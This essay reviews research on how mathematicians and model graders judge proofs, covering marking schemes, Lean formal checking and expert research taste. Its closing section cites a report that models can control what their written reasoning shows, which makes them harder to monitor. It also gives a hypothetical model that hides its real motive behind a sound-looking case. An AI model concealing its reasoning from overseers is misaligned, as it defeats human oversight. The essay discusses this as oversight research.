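Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while judging short arguments in number theory. In interviews afterwards, they typically described working out the structure of a proof and then checking each step. The recordings show that "checking" covered very different things. The mathematicians met 225 steps that they could reasonably have questioned. They accepted 122 without comment, rejected 20 and couldn't decide about 6. They had to think about the other 77 before accepting them:

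| How they satisfied themselves | Steps |
|---|---|
| Worked out a proof of the step | 15 |
| Gave an informal reason | 33 |
| Tried examples only | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

One mathematician checked the claim that $3^a + 1$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 8 for every even $a$. He tried $a = 2$, got 10, and moved on. The claim is true, because an even power of 3 is a power of 9, and every power of 9 leaves a remainder of 1. But a single example doesn't prove it, and he presumably wouldn't have accepted one as an argument in a paper.

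The 122 silent acceptances are weak evidence, since many of the steps were obvious and thinking aloud captures only what people say. The mathematicians' use of examples is more informative. Weber suggests that they may have seen how to turn an example into a proof, or may have been satisfied with high confidence. Either way, they used their knowledge of number theory to decide which examples to try and when to stop, and the criterion "check that each step follows" doesn't cover those decisions.

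Journal referees are selective too. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people about refereeing, 87 of them journal editors. Many said they don't check a paper line by line. They look for the place where the difficulty must lie, and one opens a 70-page paper at page 37 "because I know that this is where the action has to be". They also slow down when a result looks too strong for the methods used, or when the writing suddenly becomes careless. They may read a proof less closely if its author has a good record in the area.

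Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, a referee need only be "reasonably convinced" that a paper is accurate, so the official criteria omit all of these cues even though referees use them. But the editors named the cues when Greiffenhagen asked, which counts against the claim that elicitation can't recover them.

### When mathematicians describe their reading wrongly

Some of what mathematicians say about checking proofs seems to be mistaken. Several of those Weber interviewed said they first skim the whole proof to get an overview. Inglis and Alcock tested this in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012) by recording the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six short proofs. Someone who skims first should reach the last line early, but the mathematicians had, on average, used half their reading time before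 they first looked at it. One of them said afterwards that she would typically scan a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed no such scan.

Weber's mathematicians may have been describing how they read to understand a proof rather than to check it. The proofs may also have been too short to be worth skimming. But *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) later found no sign of skimming in research-level papers either.

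This is good evidence that the mathematicians had limited self-knowledge, but it gives the sceptic little support. They were wrong about the order in which they read a proof, not about what makes it valid, so a grader who followed their advice to skim first would lose only a little time.

The eye movements also partly support what mathematicians say. Mathematicians moved their gaze between lines about 50% more often than students did, mostly between neighbouring lines. In one proof, Inglis and Alcock counted how often readers looked from a line to the one before it and back again. Mathematicians did this 14.9 more times for steps that needed an unstated justification than for steps that didn't, while for students the difference was 5.0. More steps in the proof needed such a justification than didn't, so the comparison between the groups matters more than either figure. It suggests that mathematicians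 were looking for the missing reasons, as readers should when checking whether each step follows.

### Where mathematicians disagree about validity

No set of criteria can match every expert's verdict if the experts disagree. In the eye-tracking study, 5 of the 12 mathematicians rejected a proof that earlier researchers had presented as correct, and the 12 split six to six on another. All 12 rejected a third proof, which relied on the false statement that any number leaving a remainder of 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that does too. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3, which leaves a remainder of 3.

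*On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 109 mathematicians about one calculus proof and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Most who accepted the proof did not change their minds after hearing an objection that other mathematicians had raised. More should have done so if they had only missed the problem, so oversight does not explain all of the disagreement.

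In one of Weber's arguments, a student has to prove that if $n^2$ is divisible by 3, then so is $n$. The student writes $n \cdot n = 3x$ and immediately concludes that 3 divides $n$. All eight mathematicians saw how to justify the step, because a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. Five still called the proof invalid, two called it valid, and one said it depended on whether the student's course had covered that theorem. They agreed about the mathematics but weren't sure what this student was entitled to assume.

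Mathematicians can agree closely about ordinary proofs. Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021) describe a study in which Keith Weber and Jennifer Czocher showed nearly 100 mathematicians five arguments. More than 98% accepted two textbook proofs and rejected an argument based only on examples. They disagreed about the other two, with 62% accepting a proof that used a computer and 39% accepting one that consisted of a picture.

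The criterion "the proof is valid" doesn't specify what the reader may take for granted or which methods are acceptable. Someone writing criteria for a model grader can usually specify both, for instance by listing the theorems that a student may use without proof. But there is no single standard shared by all mathematicians that the criteria could state.

### Do the unstated cues find real errors?

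Referees think their criteria can reveal mistakes. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said that mistakes often come to light when some small lemma doesn't fit what the referee knows about the field. But such accounts cover only the errors that referees caught. Referees also skip passages that look plausible, and errors can survive there for years. To find out whether careless writing is a valid cue, for example, researchers would have to compare how often serious errors occur in carelessly and carefully written passages, which none of these studies did.

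The most famous case Greiffenhagen retells favours the stated criterion, because checking each step revealed an error that an expert's general impression had missed. Nick Katz sat through Andrew Wiles's lectures on his proof of Fermat's last theorem without noticing a fundamental flaw. The flaw emerged when Katz refereed the paper and emailed Wiles one question after another about the argument, until Wiles couldn't answer one.

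Some evidence from the grading of AI models' proofs points the other way. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded five models' proofs for 272 university-level problems on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the rubrics, and the experts revised them until the rubrics matched their own standards. Even so, the experts often deducted 0.5 to 0.75 for faults that Gonzalez and colleagues regard as outside the rubric. These faults included quoting an advanced theorem in place of the central argument and assuming without justification that something was finite.

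An unjustified assumption of finiteness can invalidate a proof, so if the rubrics permitted it, the experts were detecting real errors that their criteria didn't cover. But under the general scale behind the rubrics, a proof that relied on invented facts already scored 0, so the experts may only have been applying that scale. Quoting an advanced theorem is a fault in a student's coursework but doesn't make a proof wrong. The sceptic's claim that some cues missing from the stated criteria are signs of real errors is therefore plausible but not well tested.

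### Model graders with and without a marking scheme

In mathematics competitions, a marking scheme is a rubric for a single problem. One scheme gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 for each of three further steps, but caps the score at 5 out of 7 if the proof of a key lemma is flawed. If experts' written criteria leave out most of what matters, giving a model grader such a scheme should barely improve its poor grading.

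Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested this on 435 proofs that models wrote for 145 competition problems. They gave the graders the marking scheme, a reference solution, both or neither. The table shows the average gap, in points out of 7, between the experts' scores and those of three of the graders.

| Model grader | Both | Scheme only | Reference solution only | Neither |
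|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.68 |
| GPT-5 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.91 | 2.11 |

The scheme helped every grader, and helped more than the reference solution did. Without either, the three graders were 0.9 to 1.5 points too generous. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *RefGrader* that graders agreed better with people when a program first derived a rubric for the problem from reference solutions.

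Some of this improvement comes from knowing how many points to deduct, not from finding errors. The experts had marked the proofs with the same schemes, and nobody could guess from a proof alone that a particular step is worth 2 points. A grader with the scheme knows these point values as well as where to look for errors. A fairer test would ask graders only whether each proof contains an error, and where.

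*QEDBench* comes closer to this because it also counts a score of at least 0.9 as a pass. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro, which Gonzalez and colleagues considered the strongest of their seven model graders, passed 74.1% of all the proofs and 38.0% of those the experts had failed. The experts had therefore failed about one in six of the proofs it passed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs the experts had failed.

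The graders were sometimes too strict rather than too lenient. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 gave average scores about 0.15 lower than the experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues think the experts accepted routine steps that specialists leave out, while the graders penalised the missing detail. Criteria tend to omit cues such as which steps count as routine, and here that omission led the graders to reject good reasoning.

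Gonzalez and colleagues also tried a stricter rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts fell only from 0.69 to 0.67. The researchers conclude that the model's own standard of correctness affects its scores more than the rubric does. That may be right, but the two rubrics penalised many of the same errors, so even a grader that followed both might have given similar scores.

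#### Errors that the scheme names

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, provide the best evidence on whether model graders fail because of missing criteria. They created 48 flawed solutions by inserting errors into correct solutions to six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each error matched a deduction in the marking scheme.

Two human graders' scores agreed at 0.76 on quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. None of the 20 models agreed with the human grades that well, even in tests where the model had the scheme and a reference solution. The scheme covered the inserted errors, so missing criteria can't easily explain the shortfall. The models had trouble applying the criteria they were given. The two human graders gave exactly the same score only 58% of the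 time, and with 48 solutions all these figures are rough.

Ospanov and colleagues then improved the grading without changing the criteria. Their program has a model write a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7. The same model then repeatedly judges how fair one of the grades is. In round $t$, the program picks the grade $g$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{\mu}_g + c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}}$$

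where $\hat{\mu}_g$ is the grade's average rating so far, $N_g$ is how often the model has judged it, and $c$ sets how much the program favours grades it has rarely examined. It therefore spends most of its effort on the grades that are still in contention. This raised agreement by 26.4% compared with the grader that Ma and colleagues had built, which is further evidence that much of the difficulty is in applying criteria.

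Most of these methods need a reference solution or a marking scheme, and a new theorem has neither. Even for competition problems, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a grader as a reasonable proxy for experts but relies on human graders for its main results. For research problems, Scientific American reports that one team paid experts to spend two days at Harvard judging proofs written by AI. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and easy to repair, much as a journal accepts a paper "with minor revisions". Some proofs were borderline, because how easy a flaw is to repair is itself a matter of judgment.

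### When the criteria for a valid step are complete

Mathematicians can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean. Every definition and step must then be explicit, and a small program checks each step against a fixed list of rules. One rule, for example, lets a proof conclude B from A and "if A, then B". The program rejects any step that no rule allows, however plausible it looks and whoever wrote it. The rules fully define a valid step, so unless the checker has a bug, it accepts no invalid steps that an expert could catch using unstated cues.

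In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, both with versions for the proof checker Lean, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The result concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For the table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For a larger table, both combine a huge number of products, but the determinant subtracts half of them while the permanent adds them all. Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant, but the new proofs show that the permanent has none, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

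Readers can accept that the Lean proof establishes the Lean statement without trusting the model or finding its writing convincing. But someone still has to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians care about. If the definitions accidentally allowed calculations to use addition but not multiplication, the theorem would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a worthless proof. Other mistakes would become apparent because they would make the theorem false, so no proof of it could pass. For example, in a number system where 1 + 1 = 0, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant.

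An expert must therefore read the definitions and the statement carefully, and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. This still requires judgment, but the text the expert has to judge is usually far shorter than the proof.

Formal checking also doesn't show whether a theorem matters or whether its proof explains anything, and a proof written for a computer may offer a human reader very little. All eight of Weber's mathematicians said they read proofs for more than correctness, and some cared more about insight than validity.

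Ma and colleagues wrote in 2025 that automatic translation into formal languages was brittle and extremely difficult, but progress since then has been fast. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI reports that a model's proof of another long-standing conjecture was in Lean a day after the model found it. The larger obstacle is that most reasoning outside mathematics has no agreed set of rules to translate into. When a doctor infers a disease from a rash and a fever, her conclusion is more or less likely, and no rule of logic takes her from the symptoms to the disease.

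### Cues learned from human authors

Referees learned where to expect errors by reading work by people. Some of what they learned is about mathematics, such as which step of an argument is hard, and should be just as useful when the author is a model. Other cues are about authors, such as fluent writing. A person who writes about a difficult proof with the right terms and confident detail has usually understood it, because it is hard to write that way otherwise. A model can learn the style from millions of examples without the same understanding. Training that rewards the appearance of rigour can make style an even weaker sign of understanding, as it can for any quality that the rewarded criteria leave out.

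The errors that Gonzalez and colleagues describe fit this distinction. One problem required an argument about arbitrary graphs (networks of points and lines), but models assumed that the graph was finite so that their argument would end. In another, models assumed that a certain matching between two graphs existed, when the task was to construct it. A referee who went straight to the hardest step would find both errors, but one who judged by the confident writing might miss them.

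An author's record in a subject may also be less informative when the author is a model. Experts passed all of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs about differential equations but only 27.3% of its proofs in combinatorics. In graph theory, they passed 89.5% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's proofs and 15.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Human authors are also stronger in some areas than others, and referees allow for this by trusting them only in their own areas. But referees have had years to learn what a human author's good record in one area implies about another, whereas models change every few months.

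The direct evidence that polished writing misleads concerns model graders. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher on average than the experts did, and Qwen 2.5 Max 0.30 higher. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this to proofs that look rigorous but contain errors. The experts evidently recognized many such proofs as flawed. They spent more than 1,000 hours grading about 1,360 proofs, roughly 45 minutes each, which is longer than most readers would spend.

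Readers in a hurry may have to decide what kind of author a model resembles. Four of Weber's eight mathematicians said they were more likely to assume a strange step was wrong if a student had written it. One explained that he would look deeper into a colleague's proof, but usually assumed that a student's strange step was nonsense. A model's proof may read like a colleague's but contain the kind of mistakes a student makes, so a reader who responds to the style will give wrong steps the benefit of the doubt.

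None of these studies tested how human readers respond to style alone. To test this, researchers could write a polished and a clumsy version of the same flawed argument, label half the copies of each version as a model's work, and compare how often mathematicians catch the flaw.

### Judging which research is promising

Mathematics journals often assess a paper's correctness separately from its importance. Greiffenhagen reports that editors may ask a senior mathematician for a quick opinion on a paper's importance and a less famous one to check the details. One editor would let the author suggest someone to check correctness, because that judgment is close to objective, but would not want the author's colleague to judge importance.

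Importance is harder to judge by stated criteria than validity is. No rule defines a promising idea the way the rules of logic define a valid step, so an expert's unstated cues may be part of the standard itself, not just a way to find violations of it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested models on this kind of judgment by asking which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 points either way, so even the best model may have been barely better than guessing.

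Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* reports that two scored near chance and one below it. The low score could have come from guessing rather than from reversing the experts' preferences, since a model that guessed on 92 pairs would score 45% or less about one time in six. AI systems were settling famous mathematical problems in the same month, so being able to produce proofs that a computer can check evidently doesn't bring agreement with experts about which research is worth doing.

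This fits the sceptic's argument but doesn't establish it. The labels record what experts thought, not which projects succeeded, and the estimate of 77% implies that people also disagree with the labels about a quarter of the time. The models may lack valid cues that experts pick up from years of seeing projects fail. They may also lack the experts' shared enthusiasms, which would lower the models' scores without making their judgment worse. Telling these explanations apart would require carrying out both proposals in many pairs to see which produced more, which could take years.

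It is easier to test whether the experts can put their cues into words. Researchers could ask them to write down their criteria, then run the comparison with and without giving the model those criteria, much like the reproduction test for any elicited list. If the criteria raised a model's score from 50% to 75%, the experts would be able to state most of what their judgment relies on. If the score hardly changed, the criteria could be inadequate or the model could be applying them badly. Giving the same criteria to junior researchers would help distinguish between these explanations.

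### A correct argument and a true account

"Reasoning correctly" can describe the text a model writes or the process that produced its answer. Criteria for sound reasoning apply to the text. The text is *faithful* if it accurately records how the model reached its answer. A model might guess a theorem from a pattern and then write a valid proof of it, which would be correct but not faithful. An argument that contains a mistake can still be faithful if the model relied on that mistake to reach its answer.

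It hardly matters whether a proof faithfully records how the mathematician found it. Greiffenhagen observes that a reader of a mathematical paper repeats the reasoning of the finished proof, not the work of discovering it. Mathematicians routinely leave out their false starts, and readers don't consider the theorem less certain as a result.

This question matters more when people read a model's reasoning to find out what the model is doing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. It adds that other methods of oversight can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

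Better criteria for sound reasoning wouldn't reveal why a model gave its answer if the text leaves out the reason. Suppose a model recommends one of two suitable drugs and gives a sound medical case for it. A doctor could check every sentence against the best criteria available and find nothing wrong, even if the model chose that drug because the user had mentioned owning shares in its manufacturer. She would be more likely to discover this by removing the remark, asking again several times, and checking whether the recommendation changed.
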